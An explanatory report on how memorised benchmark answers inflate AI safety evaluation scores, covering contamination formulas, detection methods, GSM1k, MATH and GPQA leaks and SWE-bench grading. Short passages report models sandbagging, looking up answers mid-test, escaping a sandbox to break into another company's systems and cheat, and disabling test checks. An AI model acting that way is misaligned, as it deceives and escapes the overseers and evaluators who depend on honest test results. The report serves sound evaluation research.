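# When high benchmark scores reflect recall rather than capability in AI safety evaluations

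## What a benchmark score can and cannot show

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each task is called an item, and can be a multiple-choice question about virology, a mathematics problem or a bug to fix in a real program. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right.

Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research as well as measuring it, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two examples. In 1987, the first speech-to-text benchmark from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, showed that the most advanced AI methods could not beat crude statistical ones, and this poor result contributed to a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark, and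 the field turned to deep learning, the technique behind today's systems.

Benchmarking relies on splitting data into a training set and a test set, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes as one simple trick. Builders may do whatever they like with the training set, and researchers rank the models by their results on the test set. A good test result means something because the model has not seen those items before. This separation is hard to maintain for language models because developers train them on enormous collections of web text, and many benchmarks are also on the web.

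People want a benchmark score to tell them what a model can reliably do on tasks of a stated kind under stated conditions, including tasks it has not seen. This is the model's capability. The score covers only the items in the set, so any claim about other tasks is an inference, and it can extend far beyond what was tested. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) criticizes "general" benchmarks for this, comparing them to a storybook museum that claims to exhibit everything in the world.

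### How scores enter safety decisions

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments rely partly on tests of this sort when they decide whether and how to release a model. Test results often inform these decisions through if-then commitments, in which a developer promises in advance to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use a biological weapon.

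Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many of them built on such commitments. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model at its "High" level. At its "Critical" level, it required a halt to further development until the safeguards met a stricter standard. xAI based its thresholds on scores in public benchmarks of dangerous capabilities. The developer Magic also set numerical thresholds on benchmarks. If a model crossed one, Magic would either test more fully for dangerous capabilities and add protective measures, or halt development.

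Safeguards can depend on whether a model's benchmark score is above or below a threshold. Such thresholds seem most fragile when they use public benchmarks, since anyone can copy the items and the copies can end up in training data.

Errors in either direction cause harm. If a test overstates a dangerous capability, the developer delays or restricts a model unnecessarily, and legitimate users have to wait for it or use a limited version. In cybersecurity, those users include the people who defend networks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues against restricting cyber-capable models too heavily, because defenders need them before attackers get them. If a test understates the capability, the developer releases the model without the protections it needs. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make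 up the trained model) cannot take them back.

Memorised answers can raise a model's score on a test of dangerous capability and cause a false alarm. But an evaluator who has learned to dismiss high scores as memorisation may approve a model that does have the capability. On a test of a useful skill, such as repairing software, an inflated score leads people to trust the model with work it cannot do.

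Low scores also need careful interpretation. In experiments, researchers have observed models performing worse in tests than in other settings, which they call sandbagging. Results also vary with the prompt and the choice of examples, so it is hard to be confident that a model cannot do a given dangerous thing. Several developers responded in 2025 by applying stronger safeguards as a precaution when their tests could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

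### Two senses of recall and two of calibration

Discussions of AI tests use "recall" in both an everyday and a statistical sense. Recall from memory means producing an answer because it, or a close variant, was in the training data. Detection recall is the share of real cases, such as software flaws, that a detector finds. High detection recall is desirable because it means the detector misses few real cases, but a model with high recall from memory may have no skill.

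Precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct. Raising detection recall tends to lower precision, because a detector that reports more will usually find more real cases but also raise more false alarms. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It illustrates the choice with hiring software. An employer who fears missing a strong candidate wants high recall, while one who wants to filter out underqualified candidates wants high precision.

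In this report, "recall theater" means a high score that comes from recalling known answers but is presented as evidence of ability. It is not an established technical term. The person presenting the score need not intend to deceive anyone, and may not know where the answers came from.

In one sense of the word, "calibrating" a benchmark means establishing what real-world performance a given score corresponds to. For instance, a researcher might check whether people who do well on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting can also carry out the procedure in the lab. Without this kind of work, we don't know what a score of 80% implies about real-world performance.

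The other practice is tuning to the test, which means training or selecting a model to raise its score on a particular benchmark, whether or not the ability improves. This can happen even when the test items are not in the training data. A developer who builds fifty versions of a model and publishes the one with the best score has tuned to the test by selection alone. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) sets out the critics' case. They cite Goodhart's law, a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measure, and argue that researchers over time build models that exploit quirks of the data. Hardt thinks that benchmarks are badly broken but that researchers can repair them.

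Evaluators can also tune to the test without changing the model. They often adjust prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. If they do this using the same items they later report results on, they fit the procedure to those items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends setting aside two to five items for exploration, tuning on 70–80% of the items, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final result.

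Those settings are part of what engineers call the harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and access rules they use to run a model on a test. A score always reflects both the model and the harness. Testing a model with a prompt that suits it badly gives little evidence of what it could do with a better one, and giving a model web access changes what the test measures.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its users take it to measure. Memorised answers reduce it, but so can other flaws in a test. For example, a test of "biological expertise" that consists of vocabulary questions has poor construct validity even for a model that has never seen the questions.

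### Contamination and the evaluation gap

Benchmark answers can reach a model in two ways. In training contamination, the model's training data includes benchmark items or their answers. In runtime contamination, the model can access the answers during the test, through the web or leftover files. Evaluators can keep questions or answers private to reduce training contamination, and they can cut off the internet and clean up the test environment to guard against runtime contamination. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new programme from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that uses private questions to test models on data they have not seen. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text.

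Bengio and colleagues treat training contamination as a growing concern. Many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks that later test them, so their scores can reflect memorised answers. Whether a particular model did so is often uncertain, because most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap. Outsiders usually have to infer it from how the model behaves.

Contamination is part of a wider problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap: performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. Much of that gap would remain even if tests were free of contamination, and the report cites two studies whose results memorisation does not explain. In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) wrote code that worked, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation,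 formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In the other, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The warm models made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, while their benchmark scores stayed close to the originals' scores. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, so its examples come from older models, but the causes it describes lie largely in the design of tests, and a stronger model does not remove them.

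Benchmarks are still useful. In a notice on its draft guidance, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. But CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that they suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources, which describes most outside evaluators.

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often want to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. CSIS frames this as the additional risk a model creates compared with the tools an actor already has. A model could answer every question in a weapons-related test correctly and still provide little uplift, if a search engine would have given the same answers or if the hard part of building the weapon is getting the materials.

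### How much recall adds to a score

A simple formula shows how much memorised answers can raise a score. Let p be the model's true ability, meaning its chance of solving an item it has never seen. Let e be the share of items that are exposed, meaning their answers were in the training data, and let r be the chance that the model recalls the answer to an exposed item.

On the unexposed items, a share 1 − e of the test, the model succeeds with chance p. On an exposed item it recalls the answer with chance r, and when it does not recall the answer it still has to solve the item, which it does with chance p. The expected score S is therefore

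S = (1 − e)·p + e·[r + (1 − r)·p]

which simplifies to

S = p + e·r·(1 − p).

Anyone who knows e and r can run this backwards to recover the ability from the score:

p = (S − e·r) / (1 − e·r).

Suppose 40% of the items are exposed and the model recalls half of those, so e = 0.4, r = 0.5 and e·r = 0.2.

| True ability (p) | Score (S) | Inflation (S − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
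| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

The same exposure raises a weak model's score more than a strong model's, because recall can only help on items that the model would otherwise have got wrong, and a strong model has fewer of those. In this example, recall removes a fifth of each model's errors. The difference between the two stronger models shrinks from 0.40 to 0.32, so contamination makes the models look closer in ability than they are. If exposure differs between models, their order can also change. A model with ability 0.5 and e·r = 0.3 scores 0.65, ahead of an uncontaminated model with ability 0.6.

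Contamination matters most for models near or below a safety threshold. With a threshold of 0.55 and the exposure in the table, the model with ability 0.5 crosses it only because of recall, which is a false alarm, while the model with ability 0.9 crosses it with or without recall.

Nobody outside the developer is likely to know e, and r is hard to measure, but the formula still puts bounds on true ability. If 40% of items are exposed and r could be anything from 0 to 1, a score of 0.60 is compatible with a true ability anywhere between 0.33 and 0.60, while a score of 0.92 narrows the range to between 0.87 and 0.92. Under this formula, 40% exposure is therefore a much more serious objection to a middling score than to a very high one. With 90% exposure, however, even a score of 0.92 could come from an ability as low as 0.20.

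The formula assumes that exposed items are no easier than the rest. This can easily be false, because an old textbook question may be both widely copied and easy. A model would then do better on the exposed items even without remembering them, and an analyst who attributed the whole difference to recall would overcorrect the score. The formula also assumes that recall is equally likely whether or not the model could have solved the item without it. If recall is more likely on items the model could have solved, the true inflation is smaller than the formula gives.

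NIST's guidance AI 800-3 draws a related distinction between accuracy on the fixed items of a benchmark and accuracy on similar questions in general. The score S measures accuracy on the fixed items, while the ability p is meant to estimate the general accuracy. The two would differ to some extent even with no contamination, because any finite set of items is a sample.

### Rival explanations of a high score

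The most discussed explanation for a correct answer is that the model saw the item or a close variant in training and remembers the answer. Coding benchmarks can give unusually clear evidence of this, because many of them have a gold patch, the original human-written bug fix used as the reference answer. There are usually many ways to fix a bug, so a model that reproduces a long gold patch word for word is probably remembering it.

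In lookup, the model finds the answer during the test instead of recalling it from training data. CAISI calls this solution contamination and has seen models search the internet for walkthroughs of hacking exercises and look up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. The most drastic case came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed, according to CSIS, that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and obtained information that helped them cheat. A score from such a run does not show how well the models can do the set tasks, though the break-in was strong evidence of the capability the test was meant to measure.

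Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice formats often let a model reach the correct answer without using the method the test was designed to examine, which inflates the score. For example, if the correct option tends to be the longest or the most carefully qualified, a model can pick it without understanding the subject. New questions by the same writers in the same format might not expose the problem, because the model might do equally well on them.

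An evaluator can guide the model towards the answer. For example, a test of finding software flaws might give the model the one faulty function from a program with thousands. A correct reply then shows that the model can recognise a flaw when shown where to look, which is a real skill but a much narrower one than searching the whole program. The score is accurate, but it would be a mistake to describe it as a measure of the broader skill.

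Faulty grading can make a score too high by crediting work that does not deserve it, or too low by rejecting correct work. CAISI uses the term grader gaming for cases where a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. Its examples include models that disabled the checks in a coding test, and models that crashed a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. The way evaluators count attempts at cheating can greatly change the result. *The Automated Understudy*, from Notes from the Circus, reports that in June 2026 METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each estimate is the length of task, in human working hours, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts at cheating as failures, about 71 hours when it left those runs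 out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The remaining explanation, which is compatible with all the others, is real ability, meaning that the model solves the items and would solve others like them. A model can have seen an item in training and also be able to solve it from scratch, so proof that it remembers some answers does not show that it lacks the ability. To find out how much of the score reflects ability, an evaluator has to retest the model under conditions where it cannot rely on remembered answers.

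## Checking GSM8K and MMLU for questions seen in training

Researchers used two public tests, GSM8K and MMLU, to develop many of their methods for detecting remembered answers. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, has about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. One problem asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics.

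Recall plays a different role in MMLU than in GSM8K. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) give an MMLU question about the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, with the options appeal to ignorance, double negative, equivocation and burden of proof. They point out that even a person could hardly derive the right label, appeal to ignorance, without having met the term. A model that learned the term from a logic textbook has the knowledge that MMLU's users want to measure, while a model that learned it from a copy of MMLU may have only the answer to one question. A pupil can work out a GSM8K problem without ever having seen it.

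GSM8K and MMLU are both on the web with their answers, and researchers have developed two kinds of check for them. In direct detection, they look for evidence that the questions were in the training data. In a fresh-copy test, they write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Any change in score, or lack of one, suggests how much the original score depended on exposure or on anything else peculiar to the old questions.

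### Searching for copied text

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes how an investigator's methods depend on access. Someone who has the training data can search it for the test questions. Someone who lacks the data but can see the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) can check whether the test's text is suspiciously probable. For most commercial models, outsiders get only the output text.

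A text-overlap search lists every run of, say, eight consecutive words in each test item, so a 30-word question yields 23 runs. The investigator looks up each run in the training data and flags the item if the share of matches passes a threshold. Developers use the same procedure to remove test items from the data before training.

The search for overlapping text misses reworded questions. It can also produce false positives. The reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD contains passages from Wikipedia, so any model trained on Wikipedia will show overlap with it, whether or not the questions were in the training data.

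The choice of overlap measure can also determine whether an investigator concludes that overlap raised scores. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared several measures by the gain each one showed, meaning how much more accurate a model was on flagged items than on unflagged ones. On GSM8K, only the measure based on the longest matching stretch of text showed a significant gain, and it did so for only some of the seven pairings of a model with its training data.

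### Masking part of a question

For a closed model, an investigator can hide part of a test item and ask the model to restore it. The most telling part to hide is a wrong answer option, because anyone who knows the subject can produce the correct answer, but the question writer was free to choose the wrong ones. The model is given the question and the remaining options, is told which one is correct, and has to write the missing option.

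A model can sometimes fill in a missing answer option without having seen the question in training. If the options are 2, 4, 8 and a blank, 16 is a good guess. Someone who knows logic but has never seen MMLU might also suggest "equivocation" as a wrong answer to a question about fallacies. Successful reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the questions in training until the investigator has tried the same procedure on comparable questions that the model cannot have seen.

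### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for contamination that has a known limit on its false alarm rate and doesn't require access to the training data. The test works because the order of questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other. A model that was trained on the file may do so because it may have learned which question follows which.

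The investigator joins the questions in their published order into one long text and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The next step is to shuffle the questions many times and record the probability of each shuffled version. The result is a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the original) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles is as probable as the original order, p = 1/100 = 0.01. If 30 of them are at least as probable, p = 31/100 = 0.31. For a model that never saw the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank first, so the original does so by chance once in a hundred times. The p-value is this rate of false alarms, not the probability that the model is clean.

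In the simple version, p can never fall below 1/(shuffles + 1), so reaching one in a billion would take about a billion shuffles, each with its own run through the whole file. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the file into pieces and shuffle within each piece. For each piece, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from that of the original, then use a standard t-test to check whether the average difference across pieces is above zero. This version can reach very small p-values with about 50 shuffles per piece.

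To find out what the test can detect, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text with ten test sets planted in it. Every set planted ten or more times gave a p-value below one in ten billion. The three sets planted once gave p-values of 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, none of which is evidence of contamination. In a further run with between one and seven copies, detection became reliable at around four.

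The test found little evidence of contamination in real models. On GSM8K, the p-values for LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL were between 0.51 and 0.77. On MMLU, the p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which Oren and colleagues took as a hint of mild contamination. They did not claim proof, because they had dropped 14 of the 57 subject files. Those files had tested positive even for models that could not have trained on MMLU, so the order of their questions was probably not arbitrary.

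*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports more positive results from the same test. It covers models with about 7 billion parameters on multilingual benchmarks. On four of these benchmarks, the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral all had p-values below 0.001. These results could well reflect contamination, but the p-value is valid only if the order of the items is arbitrary. If neighbouring questions in a file share a passage, for instance, a model might assign a higher probability to the published order without having seen it.

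A clean result is also weak evidence that the model did not see the questions in training. The test looks for the benchmark file in its original order, and it was not built to find individual questions copied into forum posts or reworded for a study guide. It can miss even the full test set if that appeared only once or twice in training. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial developers do not provide.

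### A 2026 audit of MMLU

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, checked MMLU with three methods that need only public access. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B. These models were no longer the strongest available when the paper came out in March 2026.

The text search checked the web for a sample of 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. It flagged a question if more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results along with the correct answer. It flagged 13.8% of the questions overall and 66.7% of those in philosophy.

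The overall figure is a reasonable estimate of how many MMLU questions are easy to find online with their answers, but it does not identify which of them were in any model's training data. The philosophy figure is six questions out of nine, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination adds four points to accuracy, but they got this number by multiplying average accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing the models' accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions.

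In the second experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions from six subjects. One version used different wording throughout, and another replaced names with descriptions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the plain rewordings and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions. The total drop of seven points is the paper's main evidence that memory raised the scores.

That drop warrants caution for several reasons. Replacing a name with a description adds a step, so the new question may be harder even for someone who never saw the old one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the plain rewordings. The paper's breakdown by subject also implies an average drop of 11.5 points in the same experiment, which does not match the seven-point drop.

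In the third experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar masked either a wrong option or one long word in each of the 513 questions. They flagged a question if the model restored the word exactly or matched at least half of the option's words. On average, this flagged 72.5% of questions. They compare this rate with random guessing, which is a weak baseline because a fluent reader can fill in many missing words from context. The stricter count, which required the model to restore a wrong option word for word, was 14.2%. That figure is harder to explain by good guessing, but it also lacks a comparison with unseen questions.

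DeepSeek-R1's results seem to come from a fault in the set-up. It answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It restored none of the hidden words exactly, while the other models restored between 50% and 62%. Reddy M and Karmakar propose that DeepSeek-R1 stores the questions in a compressed form without their exact wording. A simpler possibility is that their software failed to read its answers properly.

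They also argue that the three methods agree on where contamination is worst. The web search and the masking do rank the four broad subject groups in the same order. The rewording experiment fits less well, because one of the two largest drops was in ethics, part of the humanities, which had the lowest contamination rate in the web search. The audit suggests that a good deal of MMLU was probably in these models' training data, but it doesn't reliably measure how much that raised their scores.

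### How far detectors can be trusted

A systematic review of 55 studies by Nourbakhsh and colleagues concluded that no existing contamination detector is consistently reliable across types of contamination, levels of access and stages of training. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) reports this finding while arguing that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. That position gives Landgrebe and Smith a reason to doubt benchmarks, but other research supports the finding.

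*Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) ran five detectors on eight benchmarks with GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and LLaMA-3-70B and found no clear agreement among the detectors on the newer benchmarks. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs* reviewed 50 papers and tested three of the assumptions behind their detection methods. Detectors built on those assumptions could do about as badly as random guessing on data from the training of real models. In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs*, a TU Wien thesis, Mathis (2025) tried to separate mathematics problems that had been in training data from those that had not. None of the methods did so reliably, and combining them helped little.

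Mathis suspects that detectors do better on obvious contamination, such as training a finished model on a test, than on stray copies a model picks up from the web. This fits the results of Oren and colleagues, who planted test sets in training data and could easily detect one that appeared ten times but not one that appeared once. A strong positive result is therefore worth taking seriously if the method has a known false-alarm rate, but a negative result from any of these methods does little to rule out contamination.

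### Writing a fresh copy of GSM8K

Researchers can compare a model's scores on a benchmark and on a newly written version of it without knowing what was in the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K and named the set GSM1k. They took the idea from a 2019 study that built new versions of the ImageNet test. If a model does worse on new problems that are no harder than the old ones, then something about the old ones was helping it.

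Most of the work went into making sure the new problems were no harder than those in GSM8K. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 remained after this stage and 1,375 passed a further quality audit. Because models do worse with large numbers, the team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

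"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" checks in several ways whether its new problem set, GSM1k, is comparable to GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when chance would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two older models trained only on data from before GSM8K did about equally well on both.

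The accuracy of newer models dropped by up to 8% on the new problems. This figure depends on the version of the paper, and the summary by Zhang and colleagues on Scale AI's website still gives 13%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

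Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability, since it scored 6% lower on the new problems. But it still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

Zhang and colleagues consider two explanations for the small gaps among the strongest models. The leading developers may have kept GSM8K out of their training data more carefully, or their models may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of a drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models. The second explanation also fits the inflation formula, in which recall adds little to a strong model's score.

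### Whether memory explains the gap

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with the largest drops were the ones that had memorised GSM8K. For each model they computed the average log probability per character of the GSM8K test set,

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where c is the number of characters and each term is the log probability of a token given the tokens before it. A model that trained on the test should assign it a higher probability.

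Memorisation measured in this way was positively but loosely correlated with the size of the drop. The paper's abstract gives a squared rank correlation of 0.36, but its analysis gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make the square only 0.13. The paper also reports a Kendall's τ of 0.29, which fits the weaker correlation better. In either case, this measure leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

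Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, had one of the largest drops in score but assigned the GSM8K test set a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned it a high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data, yet their scores barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on material resembling the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

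*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) found in experiments with GPT-2 Large that training on data from the same domain as the test often helped as much as training on the test data. In an example from Nwadike and colleagues, a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may need only a familiar pattern to solve the next. Whether this should count as contamination is debatable, since schools teach arithmetic in much the same way. Test users need to know whether the practised skill extends to problems in a different style. GSM1k can't be used to check this, because it was designed to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible.

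A newly written copy of a benchmark also becomes less reliable over time. To test commercial models, the GSM1k team had to send its problems to the companies' servers, and it promised to publish the whole set by June 2025 at the latest. Models trained after that may have seen GSM1k too.

### Telling a real drop from chance

Two sets of questions will rarely produce exactly the same score, even for a model that has seen neither. Suppose a model gets 80% on 1,200 old questions and 72% on 1,200 new ones. The usual test divides the difference by the amount of variation one would expect from chance:

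z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p̄ is the overall share correct, 0.76. The square root is about 0.0174, so z = 0.08/0.0174, or about 4.6. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap this large in either direction would occur about once in 200,000 tries.

A fall from 80% to 78% gives a z of about 1.2, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With sets of this size, gaps of less than about three points are hard to tell from noise. Researchers who test 50 unaffected models should expect two or three to pass the threshold by chance. A drop across a whole family of models, such as Phi, is therefore more convincing than a drop in a single model.

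The calculation accounts only for chance. If the new questions were harder, z could be just as large, and no formula can correct for poor matching. Many researchers skip this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

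### Planting test questions in training data

Researchers who train their own models can control exactly how often the models see test questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026) with MATH, a benchmark with 5,000 competition problems in its test set. Unlike MMLU, MATH requires the model to write out a solution. They trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on web text mixed with zero to 3,162 copies of the test set.

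Scores stayed close to those of clean models with up to ten copies of the test set in the training text, but jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, a far larger share than a test set is likely to reach by accident in a modern model's data.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with the same numbers but different wording and the other with the same wording but different numbers. Scores fell to practically zero on both, even for models that had trained on 316 copies of the originals. The models had learned the solutions as text and could not apply them to a slightly different problem. But these models were too small to do competition mathematics, so the experiment does not show how a model that can do such mathematics would combine that ability with recall.

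A single copy did not raise the score, but it did change the probabilities that models assigned to the test text. According to the trend that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted, almost all the models that had seen one copy predicted this text better than a clean model would with unlimited computing power. The order test could not detect a single copy, but it measures something different, a preference among arrangements of the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues could compare each model with an otherwise identical one trained on clean data, which outside investigators almost never have.

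Later training can hide contamination or undo it. When the researchers trained on more fresh text, the test set made up a smaller share of the training data and had less effect. They also trained the finished models on MATH's official practice problems. Models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set then predicted its solutions better, while models that had seen more predicted them worse. The heavily contaminated models were forgetting memorised solutions, even as most of them got better at problems with altered numbers. Worse test results at this stage can therefore mean that the model has lost some of its memorised answers, though a developer might reasonably think that the training has failed.

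Scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the model reproduces a 100-token solution without error 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In the largest model with 316 copies, the same change in temperature removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

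Real models do not have the same chance of error at every token, because the further they get into a memorised text, the easier the next token becomes. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t, meaning the negative log of the probability assigned to the correct token, as roughly

L(t) = E + A · t^(−α).

E is a constant error, A sets the size of the initial error, and α sets how fast that initial error shrinks. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing the whole solution. If E is well above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length, so long solutions are practically impossible to reproduce. If E is close to zero and α is at most 1, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly. If α is instead above 1, the errors shrink so fast that the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. Sampling at a given temperature roughly divides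 α by that temperature. With α = 0.8, a temperature of 0.5 gives an effective value of 1.6 and stable recitation, while a temperature of 1 leaves it at 0.8.

This suggests that outsiders could easily check for memorized answers by rerunning the test at a higher temperature and seeing whether the score collapses, especially on long solutions. A model that can solve a problem has many acceptable ways to write the solution, so a stray word should hurt its score less. The check still needs to be tested on capable models. Schaeffer and colleagues used models with at most 344 million parameters, about a quarter the size of the model that Oren and colleagues trained in 2023 and tiny compared with the leading models.

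### Reworded GPQA questions in an open model

In July 2026, the German consortium behind Soofi S, an open 30-billion-parameter model for German and English, reported a different kind of leak, involving GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the consortium had deliberately trained the model on reworded questions from 25 standard benchmarks to teach it the format of such tests. These should all have come from the benchmarks' training sets, but they also included GPQA test questions, some from its Diamond subset, in English and machine-translated German.

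The third version of the consortium's technical report attributes the mistake to how GPQA is stored on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, where it apparently lacks the usual split into training and test questions. People outside the project found the leak by looking through the consortium's published training data.

Most of the checks described above would have had trouble finding this contamination. A search for runs of eight identical words can miss a reworded question, and will certainly miss a German translation of an English one. The order test checks for the original file. Rewording the test questions again, as Reddy M and Karmakar did with MMLU, might not lower the score much either, because the model had already learned from rewordings. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, memorised solutions were useless on reworded problems, but those models had trained on exact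 copies. A model trained on the same question in several wordings and two languages may well recognise it in another wording.

We know from the leak that Soofi S had an advantage on GPQA, but not how large it was. Measuring the advantage would require new questions as difficult as GPQA's, just as GSM1k was written to match GSM8K. Graduate-level science questions are much more expensive to write than school arithmetic questions.

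## Bug fixes reproduced from memory in SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks avoid much of the effort of writing new questions because programmers already publish both problems and solutions. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its items from bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. Users had reported the bugs on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and the projects' developers had fixed them. But AI companies also train models on code from GitHub, so a model's training data may include the fix.

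### How an item is built and graded

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each item starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature that the developers later resolved. The change that resolved it contains new code, which becomes the gold patch, and new tests, short programs that check how the code behaves. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's repository (all its files) as it stood before the fix, and must edit the files without seeing the tests.

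The grader runs two groups of tests on the edited code. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and after the fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The item counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The original fix, called the gold patch, meets this standard by construction, so a model can pass by reproducing it from memory without understanding the bug.

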